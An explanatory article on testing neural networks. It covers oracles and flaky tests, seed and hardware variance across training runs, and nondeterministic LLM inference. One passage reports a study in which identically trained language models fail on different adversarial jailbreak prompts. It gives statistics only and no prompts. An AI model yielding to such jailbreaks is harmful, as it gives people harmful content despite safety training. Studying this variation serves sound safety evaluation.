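# Testing neural networks when training is random and internal features are sparse

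## What a software test assumes about a program

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Most testing is now automatic. Programmers write small tests next to their code, and a computer reruns them whenever the code changes. A neural network is also a program, but it learns its behaviour from data, and no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Many ordinary testing methods don't work on it, or work only in a weaker form. The reasons are easier to see after looking at how these methods work on a small program.

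Suppose the law exempts the first 10,000 of a person's income and takes a fifth of everything above that. In Python, a common programming language:

```python
def tax(income):
    if income <= 10000:
        return 0
    return (income - 10000) / 5
```

### Testing the tax function

A test case is an input together with some way of judging what comes out. Here one line will do:

```python
assert tax(15000) == 1000
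```

An equality assertion is a line of code that stops with an error if its two sides differ. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020), a short essay on unit tests, distinguishes two steps in such a line, calling the function on an example and comparing the result with an expected value.

An oracle makes the comparison. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. Formally, it is a partial function from what the tester did and observed to true or false, so it may give no verdict on some behaviours. An oracle can be a number the programmer worked out by hand, an earlier version of the program, or a crash, which anyone can recognise as wrong without a specification. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that can determine what the program should have done with a given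 input.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The assertion above is both for an income of 15,000, since exactly one answer is right. A check for crashes is complete but far from sound, because it would accept a tax bill of minus three million.

Programmers keep their test cases and rerun them after every change. This collection is called a regression suite, where a regression is something that worked in the old version and works less well in the new one. *De-Flake Your Tests*, by Ziftci and Cavalcanti, reports that developers at Google submit a change if the whole suite passes and look for the cause if any test fails, and that the decision to release a new version also depends on these results. This process assumes that a failure is related to the change.

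A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing under test has changed. Ziftci and Cavalcanti give the simple example of a function that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance and a test that asserts 0. In their other example, a program stores two items in a container that does not preserve order, and the test checks that the first item stored comes out first. The programmer can fix this by making the container preserve order or by letting the test accept any order. Choosing the second fix means accepting that the program was correct and that the test's oracle, the rule it uses to judge the output, was too strict.

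Code coverage is a rough measure of whether a program has enough tests. It is the share of the program's lines, or of its branches (the alternative paths at each `if`), that the tests have executed. The test with 15,000 runs the `if` and the last line but never `return 0`. Adding a test with 8,000 brings coverage to 100%, but this doesn't prove the program is correct. If the law also has a higher rate above 50,000 and the programmer forgot it, both tests still pass, even though the program calculates too little tax for people above that threshold.

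A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of random or strange inputs to another program and watches for crashes. If the tax function first had to convert typed text into a number, a fuzzer would eventually try `12,000`, and the comma would crash the conversion. The method is crude but effective. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, the study that started the field, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed unusual input to almost 90 utility programs on each of six versions of the UNIX operating system. They checked only for crashes and hangs, and they crashed 24% to 33% of the utilities. A fuzzer of this kind needs no expected values because the crash is the oracle, but it therefore can't find errors that don't cause a crash, such as the missing tax rate.

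### The three assumptions

Software testing relies on three assumptions so ordinary that people seldom state them. The first is that a program gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. The second is that someone knows, or can work out, the correct output. The third is that the program's branches divide the inputs into cases, so that testing one input from a case tells the tester something about the other inputs in that case.

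Branches are informative because programmers add them for a reason. If the law sets an income threshold at 10,000, for example, the program has an `if` at that value. Incomes of 12,000 and 15,000 go through the same line of arithmetic, so a mistake in that line will most likely show up for both.

### A neural network as a program

The basic unit of a neural network, a neuron, does very little. It takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

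$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. With weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give an activation of 4, while the inputs 1 and 3 give 0. A layer is many neurons side by side, each with its own weights, and a network is a stack of layers, each taking the activations of the layer below as input. Without the nonlinear function, the whole stack would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding.

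Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones, runs the network on a small batch of examples, and computes a loss $L$, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the procedure moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This procedure is called gradient descent, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It shuffles the examples, works through them in batches, and usually makes many passes through them. Both the starting weights and the shuffling come from a random number generator, so training again with the same code and data generally produces different weights. A saved set of trained weights is called a checkpoint.

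A language model is a network that takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary code around the network then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. The code appends the token to the text and runs the network again. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. By convention, "temperature 0" means that the code skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is also called greedy decoding.

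If such a model answers 1,000 with probability 0.9 when asked for the tax on 15,000, the earlier equality assertion passes nine times in ten on average. The test is flaky by the definition above, even though every part of the system works as its designers intended.

### Three things one might be testing

"Testing the model" can refer to testing the training procedure, one checkpoint, or the deployed system around the checkpoint, and the assumptions fail in different places for each. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international specification for testing AI systems, makes a similar distinction, with separate families of tests for data quality and for models.

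The training procedure is everything that produces a checkpoint. It takes a dataset and some settings and outputs a set of weights, which vary from run to run. Nobody can specify what the weights should be, only that the resulting network should do well. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) locate the procedure's possible bugs in the data, in the learning program that developers write, and in the framework, the library that supplies the algorithms. Branch coverage still applies to the code that loads data and runs the training loop, because it is ordinary code, but full coverage will not reveal that a tenth of the labels are wrong. The cause of a bad checkpoint is also hard to identify because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, low accuracy is typically the joint effect of all three components.

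A checkpoint is a fixed list of numbers, and on paper it satisfies the repeatability assumption completely. The same tokens go in and the same probabilities come out, though rounding on real hardware can disturb this a little. Whether it has an oracle depends on the task. For a network that reads handwritten digits, people have labelled some images, and machine learning researchers usually mean by "testing" the share of labels that the network $h$ gets right on $m$ images it did not train on:

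$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that software testers use the word "testing" more broadly, to include robustness, reliability, efficiency and how the network behaves in combination with other components. The labels give the right answer only for images that somebody has already looked at, and the network is meant to handle the others.

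The problem is worse for open-ended text. Asserting that the output equals one good summary of an article is sound, in the sense of Barr and colleagues, but far from complete, because it rejects every other good summary. The unordered container had the same problem, but a one-line change to accept any order fixed it, whereas nobody has a one-line description of all acceptable summaries.

The assumption that a program's branches match different cases in the world fails for a checkpoint, which runs nearly the same multiplications whether the input is a poem or a tax question. Each ReLU neuron does contain a small branch, since its output is either zero or nonzero. But no programmer put that branch there to match a case in the world, so it is unclear what a tester learns by testing both sides.

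Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the checkpoint, the sampling code, the instructions that developers put before the user's text, the filters, the document search and the servers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides an LLM feature into a guardrail layer that enforces policy, an orchestration layer that manages the language model, and the surrounding application. The system's behaviour is not repeatable, because outputs are sampled and because the system's parts change. Zhou notes that behaviour can change without any visible edit to the host application's code when the provider releases a new model version or somebody updates the documents that the system searches.

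Oracles also get harder to find. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, study agents, systems in which a language model calls tools over many steps. They observe that the same query may have several acceptable answers, and that which ones are acceptable can depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead asks. Many failures are visible only in the record of steps, so a tester who checks only the final output will miss them. Covering the branches in the code around the model is worthwhile, but statement and branch coverage don't measure what Huo and colleagues think matters most in an agent, such as which tools it selects and how it assigns subtasks. They find no widely accepted alternative measure.

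### How far the contrast holds

With sampling switched off, a trained checkpoint is mathematically as fixed a function as `tax`, so the usual claim that machine learning lacks determinism is too strong. Zhou writes that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning violates both. Zhou attributes the loss of determinism to random inference and retraining, but the randomness at inference comes from the sampling code, and retraining replaces one checkpoint with another. Marijan and Gotlieb write that a trained component can give different outputs in consecutive runs on constant inputs. This is accurate for many real systems, but the variation doesn't come from the weights.

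Ordinary software is less deterministic than the contrast with neural networks suggests. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Flakiness has not obviously declined since. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, examined 649 projects in OpenStack, a large family of open-source cloud software, and found 1,535 tests that were flaky across more than one project.

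The causes, however, are different. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues classified 161 repairs of flaky tests in open-source projects. In 74 of them the test had not waited properly for another process, and 32 involved concurrency, where threads running at the same time interfere with each other. Randomness accounted for 4 and floating-point arithmetic for 3. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, found a similar pattern in 559 reports from the database SAP HANA, with 130 cases of concurrency, 4 of randomness and 1 of numerical imprecision. Random draws and rounding, which cause much of the variation in neural networks, therefore account for few of the cases in either study. Another 57 of the SAP HANA reports concerned brittle oracles, such as tests that were too strict about ordering or the exact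 wording of an error message. Barr and colleagues add that most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check outputs by hand.

The usual ways of handling flaky tests also carry over badly to neural networks. In ordinary software, the variation is usually a defect that somebody can find and remove. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the repairs they studied changed the program under test, and nearly all of those fixed a real bug in it. When the cause is still unknown, Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that a failure is reported only if the test fails three times in a row. This is reasonable if the program has one true result that noise occasionally hides. With a sampled language model, the variation is part of the behaviour under test, and a model that gets a question wrong half the time would pass under this rule seven times in eight.

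## Testing a model when every training run gives a different one

A flaky test gives different results on the same program. Retraining a neural network causes a different problem because it changes the program itself, so it is unclear how many earlier test results still apply.

Practitioners often use "recipe" to mean a training procedure together with its data and settings. The claim that one checkpoint gets 94% of the test images right needs different evidence from the claim that a recipe produces models that get about 94% right.

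### Where the variation comes from

Besides the starting weights and the order of the examples, a training run often involves other random choices. When training on images, the code usually crops or flips each picture at random to add variety, which is called augmentation. Many networks also use dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few neurons. All these choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers, so the code makes the same choices whenever it is given the same seed.

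Pham, Qian and colleagues explain in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020) why the result can still differ. Several processes often prepare the training data in parallel, and a batch may arrive early if its process finishes early. The library that runs the network on a graphics processor (GPU) may time several algorithms for the same operation and keep the fastest, which can vary between runs. The GPU's parallel threads also add up numbers in whatever order they finish, which changes the rounding.

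Training feeds each result into the next step many thousands of times, so a difference in the last decimal place can grow. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights makes the final networks disagree as much as changing the seed does. Jordan (2023) repeated their experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and confirmed the result, although the effect depends on how long training lasts.

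Fixing the seed removes only part of the variation between training runs. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. With the seed fixed, the standard deviation of the accuracy was still 74% of its value with different seeds. They conclude that GPU randomness dominates, which is a bit too strong. Its share should be calculated from variances, because those add up across sources of randomness, and by that measure it is about 55%.

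Variances add only when the sources of randomness are independent, and here they don't seem to be. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained a common image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, and counted how often two runs disagreed about a test image. The runs disagreed on 14.89% of images when only the seeded choices varied, and on 14.68% when only the hardware and software noise did. Letting both vary at once added little or nothing. Apparently any one source is enough to make runs diverge, so removing only one reduces the disagreement very little.

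Engineers can make training fully repeatable by loading the data with a single process and restricting the GPU to deterministic operations. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic operations took between 1% and 111% more GPU time for ten common networks. For a network with large filters on an older chip, they took about seven and a half times as much GPU time. The extra time can be worthwhile when someone debugging a training run needs to reproduce a failure. But repeatability doesn't make the recipe less variable. A team that always trains with seed 42 gets the same checkpoint each time and doesn't learn what seed 43 would have produced.

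### How far apart the runs end up

Pham and colleagues repeated identical training runs 16 times for each of several image networks. Accuracy varied most for LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, ranging from 8.6% to 99.0% because four of the 16 runs hardly learned anything. Excluding such failures, the largest gap between identical runs was 10.8 points, from 87.8% to 98.6%.

They then fixed every seed and trained a larger network 16 times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a gap of 2.9 points that comes from the implementation alone. For photos of camels, it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a gap of 52.4 points. I would give the camel figures little weight because they match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the sample may have been tiny.

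Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that training runs still vary when the random seeds are fixed.

Those networks are old, and 16 runs show little about rare outcomes. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. The models either classified images or forecast time series such as road traffic and weather. The setup was deterministic, so only the seed varied. Of the 122 distributions of final scores tested, 71 departed from a normal distribution, 39 substantially. Forecasting accounted for 37 of those 39, and after a correction for the number of tests, only forecasting showed a systematic departure.

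The shape of the score distribution matters because a mean and a standard deviation describe a lopsided distribution badly. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an extreme underperformer if its score fell below the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Image classifiers had 1.0 such run per 100 and forecasting models had 2.83, compared with about 0.35 for a bell curve. At the forecasting rate, a team that trains a model three times has a 92% chance of seeing no extreme underperformers.

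"Extreme" here only means far from the other runs. For one forecasting model, the best and worst of 100 fully trained runs differed by 0.0008 on an average error of 0.39, so an outlier there would hardly matter. The spread also depends on the length of training. For a small image network, the gap between the best and worst of 100 runs was 11 points after ten passes through the data and 1.2 points after 200.

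### How much of the spread is luck with the test set

Jordan argues that much of the remaining gap does not reflect differences in model quality. The evidence comes from 60,000 training runs of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each run made 64 passes through the training data. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half, so picking the best seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

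To see why, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. Suppose that a run's mistake on one image is unrelated to its mistakes on the others. Its score is then the average of $n$ coin flips, each with its own bias, and the variance of the error rate between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this sum. The variation comes from the images in between, where each run has its own lucky and unlucky guesses. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Whatever is left over reflects real differences in quality, and Jordan proves that a small rescaling makes it an unbiased estimate of their variance:

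$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

This gives a real standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

For tasks with two classes, one can even predict the noise without training many times. The prediction assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: among images that a share $q$ of the runs call a cat, a share $q$ really are cats. For such an image there is a probability $q$ that it is a cat, in which case a share $1-q$ of the runs are wrong, and a probability $1-q$ that it isn't, in which case a share $q$ are wrong. The expected error is $2q(1-q)$. The variance of the coin flip is $q(1-q)$ either way, exactly half as much. Averaged over the test set, the variance between runs is therefore about

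$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

If a model gets 6% of 10,000 images wrong, its error rate would have a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points across training runs, so a difference of 0.3 points between two runs is not unusual.

Jordan states limits to this argument. After only four passes through the data, nearly all of the variation was real (0.52 of 0.56 points). The same was true when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, by training it further on a small task (2.08 of 2.24 points), but for the smaller BERT-base only 0.21 of 0.80 points were real. Real variation also grew when the test images differed in kind from the training images. It was 0.257 points on sketches of objects, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photos. Much of testers' work involves fine-tuned models or unfamiliar inputs, so the reassuring result applies less widely than it first seems to.

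### Equal scores and different behaviour

Results for language models are also mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the values that training adjusts). Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and in both the loss had jumped during training, so anyone checking the training log could have spotted them. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed.

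Models trained from different seeds can have similar accuracy and still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often such models chose the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was about 0.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across seeds in the same family of models. The larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smallest did not. Agreement was highest on frequent words and lowest on rare ones.

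Image networks also vary most where examples are scarce. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect an attribute in photos of celebrities, using data in which men with that attribute made up 0.8% of the examples. The rate at which it missed the attribute varied up to 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for everyone.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If two cues predict the label equally well in the training data, an arbitrary detail such as the seed can determine which one the network relies on, and an ordinary test set can't show which one it is.

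This differs from the better-known problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped on the training data, so one would expect every run to use it and to fail in the same way without it. With underspecification, some runs fail and others don't. To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices and ran stress tests on them. The tests scored the models on separate subgroups and on data that had changed in a known way, and checked whether an irrelevant edit changed the answer. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

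Safety behaviour is a recent example. Language models first learn to predict text in a long pretraining, then learn, among other things, to refuse harmful requests in a shorter post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and post-trained every resulting model twice, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 adversarial safety prompts 20 times, and a separate model classified each answer as a refusal or not. To test whether two models failed on the same prompts, Chang and colleagues correlated their failure rates across prompts and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

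| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same dataset, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the dataset nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Some prompts are harder than others for every model, which raises all four numbers. But a new pretraining run changes the pattern of failures a lot, and a new dataset adds little to that. The same-seed figure comes from one dataset, on which Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. The reruns resembled the original only slightly more than a run with a new seed did. The models at 0.984 therefore share a particular run, and repeating its seed doesn't reproduce it.

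When a model failed on a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model from the same pretraining run also failed at least that often in 75.0% of cases, and a model from a different run on the same data did in 60.9%. A list of failures found in one checkpoint is therefore worth keeping for tests after retraining, but the new checkpoint will also have failures that nobody has looked for.

The dataset had more influence on a model's overall failure rate, explaining 49% of the variance. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model for each misordered them in 23.4% of cases. The judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 0.528 to 0.278. Human labels on four of the models still showed the difference between runs. Nobody knows whether the difference is as large in today's biggest models, because repeating their pretraining is so expensive.

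### Deciding what a result is about

A company about to release one checkpoint should test that checkpoint. Training more models from its recipe doesn't help with the release decision, because their performance doesn't affect users. The test results no longer apply once the company retrains, even with the same recipe.

A claim such as "this dataset gives safer models" is about a training procedure, and comparing one training run per dataset can't support it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this point in *The MultiBERTs* about BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a few released checkpoints. They trained 25 new BERT models. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new models, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse than all of them on another. Small differences in the training setup may partly explain these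 exceptions.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets. They then retrained one configuration with three random seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect they had been interpreting was smaller than the spread of these scores. They reasonably advise running the seed control before any other comparison.

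They also give a formula for the number of runs that each side of a comparison needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference one hopes to detect, then

$$S \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

gives a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs a side and one of 3.2 points about 40. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. Three runs are enough to expose a serious problem, but they pin down $\sigma$ very poorly: the 95% interval here ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. And if the worry is a rare bad run, even ten may not be enough. At the rate Coakley and Gundersen found in forecasting, it takes about a hundred runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

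**Separating the seed from the test set.** Suppose a team averages the scores of $S$ runs on the same $n$ test items. The variance of that average has three parts:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}{S\,n}$$

$\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures real differences in quality between runs, $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ measures differences in difficulty between items, and $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ measures the luck of a particular run on a particular item, which Jordan models as coin flips. A bigger test set does not reduce the contribution of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and more training runs do not reduce that of $\sigma_{\text{item}}$.

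To estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the team records which items each run gets wrong and applies Jordan's formula. Suppose ten runs on 1,000 questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the coin flips account for 1.2. The real standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, is then $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 1.2^2} = 0.9$ points. With few runs, the difference under the square root is unreliable and can even be negative, in which case the team has too few runs to estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$.

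Sellam and colleagues estimate the total uncertainty of the average without a formula. They draw seeds at random from those available, allowing repeats, do the same with the test items, and recompute the average score. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the resulting averages shows how uncertain the original one is. If each pretrained checkpoint exists both with and without some change, the two versions should stay together in the draw, because much of the variation between seeds then cancels out.

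A team that has trained several models but can deploy only one may also want to know which is typical. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) compares one model's outputs with the pooled outputs of all the runs. Its measure is roughly the share of test examples you would have to discount before the two distributions look alike, and it detects differences that accuracy misses.

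Researchers can usually afford only one training run of a large model, but they have found several partial workarounds. One is to measure the variation on a smaller model. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two methods of cleaning web text for pretraining, uses five seeds per method, but only at its smallest model size. The worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other, so the ranking at that size is reliable. Applying the same spread to larger models assumes that variation doesn't change with size, and the results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that it does.

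Another approach is to repeat only the most important configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds for one central setup, a 3-billion-parameter model. The average benchmark gains for the three seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which is convincing evidence of an improvement. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either a benefit or a harm.

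Repeating a run with the same seed is a check that seems to take less compute. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, does this in four settings, and the loss changes by at most 0.0029. The paper presents this only as a check of repeatability. On ordinary GPUs, such a rerun may also indicate how much results vary between seeds, since Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns differed almost as much as runs with new seeds. If training is deterministic, the rerun adds no information because it is identical to the first run.

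If none of this is possible, the team can still report the result for the checkpoint it tested and rerun all the tests on the next one.

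## Making a model's answers repeatable

A team that tests one finished checkpoint no longer has to deal with randomness during training, but the same prompt can still get different answers. One cause is sampling, which developers add on purpose. The other is an unintended effect of computer arithmetic, and it remains when they switch sampling off.

### Sampling with a seed

Sampling is the easier of the two to control, because a seed fixes the draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most serving programs do it. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program takes the network's score $z_i$, adds a random number $g_i$ scaled by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the largest total:

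$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

If the $g_i$ follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. The same seed produces the same $g_i$, and a temperature of 0 removes them, which leaves greedy decoding. In both cases, the choice depends only on the scores.

Each request also needs its own random numbers. If all the requests on a server drew from one stream, one request finishing early would change the numbers the others got. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system that ties the random number generator to the request for this reason.

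A server that computed exactly the same scores every time would therefore produce the same text every time, with or without sampling, but most servers' scores vary between runs.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a fractional number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum, even when every step is rounded correctly. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Starting from the right, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

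Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 binary digits for the fraction, which amounts to between two and three decimal digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has 10 binary digits for the fraction, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results differ in the last bit in BF16 but are identical in FP32. More digits make such differences smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. For example, the order in which 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 are added changes the result even in FP32.

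Each activation in a language model is a sum of thousands of products, so there are a great many orders to choose from.

### From a busy server to a different answer

In training, GPU threads can add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. People usually blame this for the variation in a model's answers, as do Yuan and colleagues, but Horace He argues in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a trained language model hardly ever uses such shared totals when answering a prompt.

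In one simple experiment, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, even though the GPU ran many threads and rounded throughout. There are usually enough separate sums to give each processor its own. When several processors have to share a sum, the software combines their parts in a set order. Among the operations common in language models, Thinking Machines Lab names only one that still relies on shared totals for speed, and it is used to compute gradients during training.

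The real cause is the varying size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The size depends on how many people are using the server. The GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, and the software chooses the kernel, or how it divides the work, to suit the batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for each request. With one request, the kernel splits the sum over two processors to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, each processor can take whole sums, and the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, the numbers 1000, 1, 4 and 4 add up to 1010 with one request and 1000 with four.

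No information passes between the requests. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same requests, grouped in the same way, would give the same results. But a user controls only one of those requests, so the user needs batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests processed with it. Most fast kernels lack this property, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

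A change in the last digits usually makes no difference, because greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. It can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs chose different words and then continued from different text.

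In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such texts diverge. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time, then again on a server with ordinary batching, generating 512 tokens for each request. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and for some requests all 512 did. After the first mismatch, the two texts seldom agreed for more than a few tokens.

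Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". An equality assertion on the full text would therefore be flaky, even at temperature 0. Whether an assertion on the birthplace passed consistently would depend on how the tester worded the expected answer.

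### How much the scores change

A different wording matters less if the final answer is the same, so Yuan and colleagues looked at accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 points in FP16 and zero in FP32.

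The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 corresponds to fewer than three problems, since the test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The configurations also differed in hardware, which wouldn't change between requests to a single server. Still, a single greedy run on AIME'24 in BF16 isn't enough to tell which of two models is better if their scores are a few points apart.

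Reasoning models' outputs vary more because their long answers give near-ties more chances to occur. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, the length of an answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For a non-reasoning model of the same size, answer length varied by only about 210 tokens and accuracy varied by 1.71 points.

FP32 nearly eliminates the divergence. On the 500 problems, more than 90% of answers diverged somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16, converts each one to FP32 just before it is multiplied, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The order of addition can still vary under LayerCast,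 but it affects the results less, so near-ties become rarer but still occur.

### Fixing the order of addition

The other remedy is to add the numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each token collects information from earlier ones). For matrix multiplication, this mostly means dividing the work the same way for all batch sizes.

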